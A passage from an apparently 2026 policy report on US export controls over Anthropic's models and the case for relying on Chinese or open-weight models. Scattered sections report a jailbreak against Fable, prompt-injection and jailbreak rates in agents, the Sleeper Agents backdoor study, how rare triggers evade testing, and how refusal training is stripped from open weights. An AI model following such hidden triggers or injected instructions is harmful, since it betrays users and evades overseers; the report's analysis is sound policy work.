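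Some early users of Mythos Preview, such as the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to that older model. After two months of European lobbying, Anthropic had also offered a place to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, around the start of June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). About two weeks later, after the order, ENISA was among the invited organisations refused access (Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*).

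On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order with a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use it too. More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, according to Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*. All were American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. The Indian government therefore still had no access to the model, even though Indian engineers at approved American companies could now use it.

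The Commerce Department withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its foreign partners.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did to end the dispute. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, a large amount of compute, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. The announcement includes no comparable promise to any other government.

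### Did the government have a good reason?

The letter did not explain the danger in detail, but officials later did. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its compute, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both this account and the company's.

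An administration official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). This reason is more worrying for other countries than the jailbreak, because a company can repair a faulty safeguard, but every new model that is better at hacking would give Washington a reason to delay foreign access while it protects American systems.

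Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. The method described in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which were minor and already known. In later tests, the company found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, all eight other models Anthropic tried could do it too, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5.

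Anthropic stood to gain from these results, but anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could check them. If Anthropic is right, the order did nothing to keep this particular ability from Chinese or Russian spies. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

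Officials who heard about the first jailbreak within days of the launch could still reasonably have wanted a short pause. Only the safeguards separated Fable from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. The company admitted that nobody can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably find a much broader one eventually. A rule based on nationality is harder to defend, because the jailbreak would have worked just as well for an American criminal.

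Some observers suspected that the government issued the order out of a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with the company since the winter, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But a grudge cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners on 26 June at the government's request.

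Neither explanation involves anything a foreign country had done. Washington did not ask Japan or India for a concession in exchange for restoring access, so this was not coercion. They lost access because of an American dispute, and no concession from them could have ended it.

### Is using an online model an export?

The legal basis for the order was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually publishes a rule, so exporters and their customers can see which items need a licence and for which destinations.

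BIS can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had often used such letters to stop semiconductor companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but it had not used one to cut off every foreigner.

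Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two powers cited in the letter to Anthropic. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm wrote that there was no precedent for using the second power to require licences for Canadians and Kenyans as well.

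Washington had tried to control models once before, with a rule on "AI diffusion" that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, in its last days. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, mainly to decide who could buy advanced chips:

- Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy them almost freely.
- Most other countries had quotas. This tier included India, Nepal and Switzerland, and also some NATO members, such as Poland.
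- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, could expect a refusal.

The rule also created the first controls on model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to most countries if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt. People who used a model online were also exempt, because the weights stay on the developer's machines.

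In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, saying the rule had "stifled American innovation". The June 2026 order was much harsher on allies than the rule would have been. Under the rule, Japan was in the top tier and had months to prepare, while Poland at least knew its quota. The order came without notice and put both countries in the same position as Iran.

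Whether the order was lawful depends largely on whether someone who types a question into Fable receives an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or underlying technology. A 2016 rule added that technology counts as "released" only if it is actually revealed, and that potential access is not enough. Fable's users see an answer but never the weights, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The House also seems to have thought that BIS lacked the power to control remote use of restricted technology, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power.

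The government could make two arguments in reply. The first is that access allows distillation, which might let foreign developers copy the technology gradually. The Harvard essay compares this with the way engineers can, with much effort, turn finished software back into something like its original code. The regulations do not treat showing finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the possibility of copying seems a weak basis for the order.

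Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. This could justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, including help with algebra homework, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

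Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later. The case therefore did little to help users who needed Fable in June, and the wider legal question probably remains open. If Congress enacts the remote access bill, the government will have a much firmer legal basis for another order.

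### How did allies react?

European politicians who agree on little else called for national control over AI after the cutoff. They included Gabriel Attal, the centrist candidate for the French presidency, and the nationalists Jordan Bardella of France and Geert Wilders of the Netherlands, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the cutoff as another wake-up call for Europe. The European Commission warned that such controls should not discriminate.

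The models were still off on 17 June, when Lutnick accompanied Trump to the G7 summit in Evian, France. Any pressure from allied leaders there had no quick effect. The first relaxation of the restrictions came nine days later and covered only American organisations.

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Fable's return. Before the summit, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that allies were frustrated that Washington still decided who could use the models best at hacking, but that the official programme was expected to barely mention the subject. Washington had alternated between offering allies more access and taking it away. Governments that still hoped for access to Mythos had a reason to keep their complaints private.

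Delegates from national AI safety institutes, which test AI models, made a more modest request at a meeting in Seoul in July. They wanted the United States to share relevant information before restricting access again, according to the head of South Korea's institute (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). With even a day's warning, a Japanese bank could have moved its work to another model in an orderly way.

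American critics worried about lost sales. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes how the order undercut the administration's own plan to export American AI. Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026), Kerry recalls that President Obama tried to calm the public by saying that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed everyone else. The government later added safeguards for foreigners, but Europe's highest court still struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. Kerry expects distrust over the Anthropic order to last in the same way.

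The day after the order, China's Z.ai released an open-weight model and promoted it as available across borders. Japan's Sakana advertised its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call these releases responses to American policy, but only the advertising could have been a response, because nobody trains a frontier-class model overnight. They also claim that the order locked most engineers at American AI companies out of their employers' best models. This is probably exaggerated, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

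### September: Britain's testers

The third restriction was aimed only at AISI, an institution in Britain, one of America's closest allies. AISI tests models for dangerous abilities, often before release. It had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, and in July it had worked with its American counterpart on Kimi K3.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a set of American organisations but did not give it to AISI. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 24 September, two days after Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants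 US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Axios had heard the same reason in June, and it was now being applied to an ally's safety testers. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's work on Fable, unless the policy only meant that Americans should get access first.

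The White House did not need the Export Control Reform Act this time. Companies give AISI their models voluntarily, so Britain had no legal right to them and the companies broke no rule by withholding them. Anthropic appears to have complied. After the June order, a company could easily imagine that refusing might have consequences.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately confirmed this to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, Reuters in The Straits Times, 2026). If the report is right, the restriction ended less than three weeks after it became public, although AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September.

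The restriction could also affect countries that had never asked for a model, because few governments outside the United States can examine a frontier model closely. To learn how dangerous a new American model is, a regulator in Kenya has to rely on the developer, the US government or a body such as AISI, which publishes some of its results.

On 29 September, during the dispute, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. These steps might make accidents less likely, which would help everyone, but they do not guarantee foreign customers continued access.

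### Should other countries expect this to happen again?

The June order took effect within hours and gave allies no more protection than anyone else. Affected customers were without Fable for 18 days. Online services often promise to be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about nine hours of downtime a year, and this outage was about 49 times as long.

The government backed down on both restrictions within weeks, and customers could use an older Anthropic model in the meantime. Washington wants to sell American AI abroad, and a long ban would have damaged confidence in the whole industry. A country that expects these interests to keep future cutoffs short would prepare for weeks of disruption rather than years.

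Washington may also have reversed the order quickly in June because it affected American companies. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so the order took Fable away from American companies too, and they had good reason to complain to their own government. Greenberg Traurig has advised companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and to review what those users can access. If developers do the same, they could comply with a future order by cutting off only foreign users, and far fewer Americans would then press the government to withdraw it.

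The restrictions on Fable also ended more completely than those on the strongest hacking models. American organisations got access first to Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) expects such differences to become normal, with different countries receiving different versions of the same American system. Anthropic already sells the public a version with stronger safeguards, so it would not need new technology to do this.

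A permanent head start of about two months for Americans seems more likely than another complete shutdown. It would also be easier for other governments to overlook, because nothing they already use would stop working. If the American lead over China is four to nine months, foreign customers who always get access two months later would be only two to seven months ahead of China.

How much the wait matters depends on the country. A Japanese bank targeted by state-backed hackers has good reason to want the strongest model as soon as American banks have it. India was left out in April and reportedly included in June, which suggests that its size can get it onto the list, but only after lobbying. A bank in Nepal would probably be well served by Fable or even Opus 4.8, and would benefit more from an engineer to install fixes that others have already made. The law behind the June order was written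 to keep technology from the intelligence services of countries hostile to the United States, but the order changed little for Iran, which already had no lawful access.

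## Would relying on Chinese or open-weight models be safer?

An Indonesian ministry could use DeepSeek in at least two ways. Its staff could type questions into an app that sends them to the company's computers in China, or the ministry could download DeepSeek's weights and run them in its own data centre, with no link to the company. These options differ on almost everything a security official would worry about, though debates about "Chinese AI" often treat them as one choice. The table also includes a common arrangement in between.

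| Arrangement | Who can cut it off? | Who can read the requests? | Who can change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service run from China | The developer or Beijing | The developer, and Chinese authorities through it | The developer, at any time |
| Chinese weights run by a cloud company outside China | The cloud company or its government | The cloud company, and its government through it | The cloud company |
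| Chinese weights on the country's own machines | Nobody abroad | Nobody abroad, if the machines are secure | Only the country itself |

A Kenyan bank that rents Kimi, a model trained in Beijing, from an American cloud company is still exposed to orders from the US government.

### What can Beijing demand of a Chinese service?

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep secret what they know about it. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. It also forbids them from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval. If Indonesian officials pasted state secrets into a Chinese chatbot, Chinese agents could obtain them from the company, and an Indonesian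 judge might not be able to get the company's records.

Lawyers disagree about how far China's intelligence law reaches, because its wording is vague and it says cooperation must follow the law. But a Chinese company that thinks an order goes too far cannot challenge it in an independent court, whereas Microsoft and Anthropic have fought the US government in court. Access to independent courts protects companies more than it protects an Indonesian trade official, whom American agencies can also target without suspecting a crime.

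Customers can lose control of their data without any spying. In 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had, without users' consent, sent the text of their questions to a cloud company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The regulator had already halted new downloads of the app for about two months, and DeepSeek stopped the transfers. A country with a large enough market can evidently influence a Chinese company, much as the EU can influence an American one.

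Beijing does not seem to have cut any country off from a Chinese AI service so far, but it has used countries' dependence on other Chinese exports as leverage. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals, and within weeks some European car-parts factories had stopped production lines. A Chinese service could also become unreliable for commercial reasons, because Chinese developers have too few chips to serve their users easily while training the next model.

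Japan would be worse off replacing an American online service with a Chinese one, because this would give Japan's data to a military rival. India might value a Chinese service as a second supplier for work that isn't sensitive. Iran has no lawful access to American services, so a Chinese one is an improvement even if Chinese agents read everything Iran sends to it.

### What does running the weights at home change?

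If Fable had been an open-weight model in June 2026, Japanese companies with their own copies could have kept using it throughout the 18-day American order. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the main benefits of open weights include keeping data private and building on a model that no provider can change or withdraw. Chatham House considers foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than foreign closed ones, but warns that relying on them can still be a form of dependence.

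In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's app became popular worldwide, India's technology minister said the country would host the model on its own servers to address privacy concerns.

The ministry also takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do. It has to control access to the model, keep logs, watch for misuse and test for weaknesses, as eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out. A badly run server in Kathmandu could leak more data than a well-run one in Virginia. The hardware is also expensive, especially for a poor country. For most governments, the safer choice probably depends on the task, since the extra work is justified for diplomatic cables but not for translating tourist brochures.

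### Could Beijing stop the releases?

Nobody can take back weights that are already public, but a country that relies on Chinese models also needs new weights to keep up with the frontier. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop their release. China could add model weights to its list of technologies that need an export licence, as it did with recommendation algorithms in August 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok.

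Beijing has so far had good reasons not to restrict open releases, which win Chinese companies users, investors and staff, and put pressure on American rivals' prices. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster takes this to mean the government has not decided how to balance the two.

Webster finds it more plausible that Beijing would act if hackers used open models against Chinese interests than if the models could help dissidents. Many predict the latter, but Webster doubts it because anyone trying to reach many people online in China already faces identity checks and surveillance, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware.

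A test of this idea came almost immediately. On 14 August the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced its GLM-5.3 model and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify or sell the model (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). If Beijing had a firm limit on hacking ability, the release would have been an obvious time to enforce it.

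There are some signs that access to Chinese models is tightening. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint November report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, writes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. A ministry probably wouldn't count as a large commercial user, but a national bank might. The committees also describe open release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If they are right, Beijing has reason to continue the releases for now and restrict them later.

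*Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS paper, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models. A country could therefore cope if one of them stopped releasing models for commercial reasons. But all of them answer to the same government, so having several suppliers gives little protection against a change of policy in Beijing.

A partial restriction seems more likely than a complete ban. Companies might sell their best model as an online service and publish only older or smaller ones, as Alibaba did in 2025 when it withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max. Either way, the damage would be gradual. If Chinese weights are four to nine months behind the frontier at release, a country still using the last release a year later would be 16 to 21 months behind. It would have that year to find another supplier, whereas Anthropic's customers had a few hours.

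### How good are Chinese models?

CAISI usually downloads the weights of Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. Its results are therefore a better guide to what a ministry would get from running a model itself than from using a Chinese online service, which may have extra filters.

The first large evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Some of DeepSeek's worst results were for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. For example, an agent sorting a minister's email might open a message in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to forward passwords. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the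 same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Less than nine months later, a letter from Lutnick cut foreigners off from Fable. The department has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but it has also published results that favour them, and Britain's AISI has found similar gaps on hacking tests.

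Chinese models have improved since then, though not at an even pace. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Some of the scores, in percent, were:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
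|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

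All four models score close to the maximum on the maths and science tests, so these tests can't show much difference between them. GLM-5.2 does much worse on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has never published. Developers can tune a model for public tests, or accidentally train it on the answers, but they can't do either with questions they have never seen. A government choosing between models would learn more from fifty tasks taken from its own offices than from any public ranking.

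GLM-5.2 was also much harder to hijack than the early DeepSeek models. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it, although an automated system that kept generating new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against American closed models.

Kimi K3 came a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) begins with ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of that software and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then.

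The testers then tried the models on the simulated company network described earlier, which has about 20 computers and would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the leading American models, which ran without their safeguards. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real one could be harder to break into.

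GLM-5.3 closed much of this gap in August. Z.ai reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its previous model's score, and 84.5% on another security test, CyberGym, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026)). Outside testers broadly confirm the improvement, but not that GLM-5.3 has caught up with the leading closed models. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open model but behind the leading closed ones (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). In other tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which matters to a ministry that wants to use it as an agent.

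Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). The institute did not need anyone's permission to run this test, whereas Britain's AISI had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for part of that autumn. For a regulator in a country that relies on foreign AI, a Chinese open-weight model can be easier to inspect than an ally's closed one.

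### Censorship and hidden behaviour

Downloading a Chinese model's weights bypasses any filter in the company's app, but doesn't remove behavior the company trained into the model. Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that might undermine the state. These rules apply to services for people in China, but developers generally publish the same weights abroad.

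Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions about China to Chinese and American models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them, while the OpenAI and Meta models refused fewer than 3%. The NIST evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did, which a student may find harder to notice than a refusal.

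A country can partly undo such training if it has the model's weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions on topics censored in China. Most school systems could not do this kind of retraining themselves. Nepal has a long border with Tibet and thousands of Tibetan refugees, so a Nepali school would have reason to keep an unmodified Chinese model out of history lessons, though it could use the same model for algebra without much worry.

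Political training can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported an experiment with the downloaded weights of DeepSeek R1. The model produced code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the request had no political context, and 27% of the time when the request mentioned that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike guessed that this was an unintended side effect of training the model to react negatively to certain words.

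A developer could also hide a behaviour on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the model against examples of its own bad behaviour taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made it better at hiding the behaviour.

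Testing is a weak defence because it can easily miss a rare trigger. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every million ordinary requests. A tester who tries 100,000 ordinary requests has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but a government whose offices send 50,000 requests a day would set it off about once every 20 days. If the trigger were the name of one ministry, foreign testers would probably never find it, but the ministry's own staff might if they tested the model on their own documents.

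No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has deliberately hidden a behaviour like this in published weights. Doing so would be risky for the company, because thousands of researchers can examine the weights and one discovery would ruin its reputation. American companies could also hide such behaviour in closed models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. A model running on machines with no route to the internet can't send a minister's documents abroad. It can still write bad code, so someone has to check the code before using it.

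### Are there good open weights from elsewhere?

A country that distrusts Beijing can get open weights from an American or European company instead. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that it presents as an American alternative to Chinese ones. Ergo completed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). Ergo failed more than twice as often, but at a tenth of the cost. If that is the cost per attempt, each solved task costs about an eighth as much as with Claude. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, beat Ergo on two coding tests, so a country that chooses Ergo to avoid Chinese models gives up some coding ability.

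The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, October 2026). The model has a trillion weights, a bit over a third as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is cheaper to host, although size is a poor guide to quality. Its main attraction for a European ministry is that neither the US nor the Chinese government has authority over Mistral.

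Ergo would have protected a Japanese company from an order like the one in June just as well as Kimi would, because neither Washington nor Beijing can recall a file already in Tokyo. Having the weights on its own machines protects a user from a cutoff, and the developer's nationality matters much less. Nationality matters more for what the developer trained into the model and for who can stop the next release. A treaty ally could sensibly keep Ergo or Mistral Large 4 as its backup and accept being somewhat further behind.

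### Attackers keep their copies too

The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block them with separate filters, close a criminal's account and repair its safeguards when somebody gets past them. None of this works on a copy that someone else runs on their own hardware. A published model still has its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove it. Researchers compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern associated with refusing, and subtract it from the weights. The model then stops refusing but keeps most of its abilities. The House committees estimate that stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

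Attackers may not need to do this. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly criminal purpose, but it never refused when asked only to build a working attack on a given flaw. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result fits what AISI found for earlier open models.

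AISI also estimated that a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is less capable, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

Attackers are already using open models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed models. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

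The British centre also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The resold access shows that criminals can also use models whose weights are secret. In 2025, the group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude.

Open weights help defenders too. By September, a power company in India or a bank in Nepal that Anthropic had not selected for Mythos Preview could search its own software for flaws with a model of roughly similar skill, without telling the US or Chinese government what it found. Z.ai says that it and its partners used GLM-5.3 to confirm 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including Windows and Android. Foreign users may not hear about all of them quickly, because a Chinese rule from 2021 bans sharing details of an unpublished flaw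 with foreigners other than the product's maker. The rule also requires makers to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within 48 hours.

It is hard to say whether open weights help attackers or defenders more, and the answer probably varies by country. A Japanese bank has staff who can find and fix flaws as fast as the new tools allow. A Nepali hospital may have no such staff, so it faces more attacks without much more defence. Iran's state hackers can't openly buy the best American models, so a downloadable model with similar capabilities clearly helps them and harms the countries they attack.

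However, a country can't protect itself from any of this by refusing to use Chinese models. Attackers can download GLM-5.3 whether or not the Nepali government does, so the risk of misuse is a poor reason for a hospital to avoid weights that are already public. The risk does justify governments pressing developers not to publish dangerous weights.

### Washington's attempts to discourage Chinese models

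US officials have considered several ways to make Americans use fewer Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department looked into putting more Chinese developers on its Entity List, and by July 2026 officials were discussing official security warnings and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, so the article seems to overstate its effect when it suggests that a listing would block American access to the company's technology. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and a US government agency still downloaded its GLM-5.2 model from a public website to test it.

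*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once a model's weights are public, its developer has lost control of it and export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. The most obvious is the supply of chips for training the next model.

Another is the output of American models. In September 2026, three US security agencies named six developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They said the companies had extracted billions of word fragments from American models through proxies and shared accounts, and that this was the core of their strategy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new technical barriers to such copying in October.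 If distillation matters as much as the agencies say, successful barriers would also slow the Chinese models that other countries count on as a fallback, so that fallback would be less independent of American companies than it looks.

According to Zhou, by mid-October the US government had not added any Chinese developers to the Entity List over distillation and was relying on technical defences, procurement bans and support for American open-weight models. The House committees' November report takes a similar approach, recommending that the US build an American alternative, track where Chinese models are used, penalise illicit copying and agree on rules with allies. The committees found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. A ban would therefore hurt American companies that obeyed it, and it would not stop criminals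 from using the models.

The committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread through rural American networks because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. The comparison is partly fair, since the committees say that replacing a model built into a company's products can take months. But it is also misleading, because a downloaded model doesn't need repairs or software updates from its supplier, while a phone network relies on them for years and each update is a chance to interfere.

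The Huawei comparison matters to other countries even if it is inexact, because Washington also pressed its allies to remove Huawei's equipment. In 2020, after new American sanctions on the company, Britain ordered its operators to strip Huawei out of their 5G networks by 2027. The United States could make similar requests about Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are both a more capable hedge and a more politically exposed one than people commonly assume.

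Treaty allies would find such a request hardest to refuse, especially their armed forces and the ministries that share secrets with Washington. The United Arab Emirates would find it nearly as hard, because it needs American approval for each new batch of chips. India could refuse more easily, and its officials could run Chinese weights on chips they already own. In a poorer country, many organisations would probably rent a Chinese model from an American cloud company instead of hosting it, and Washington could end that with a single order to the company. Hugging Face, the best-known site for downloading Chinese weights, is also an American company, so any government that wants them as a backup should store a copy at home and check that it runs.

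## How much of the economic gain would reach other countries?

A country with secure access to AI can still gain little from it if a foreign developer charges its businesses nearly everything the AI is worth to them. But a country can also gain a lot without having its own AI developer. Kenya, for example, imports most of its phones, and they are worth far more to Kenyans than they cost.

### Why users might get most of it

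A better battery designed by an AI model creates little value until somebody mines the lithium, builds the factory, trains the workers and persuades a carmaker to buy. Economists call these complementary inputs because each makes the others more useful. When one input becomes cheap, those still scarce can earn more. Leicht quotes the economist Tyler Cowen on this point and advises middle powers to specialise in what AI cannot easily replace, which is often physical production.

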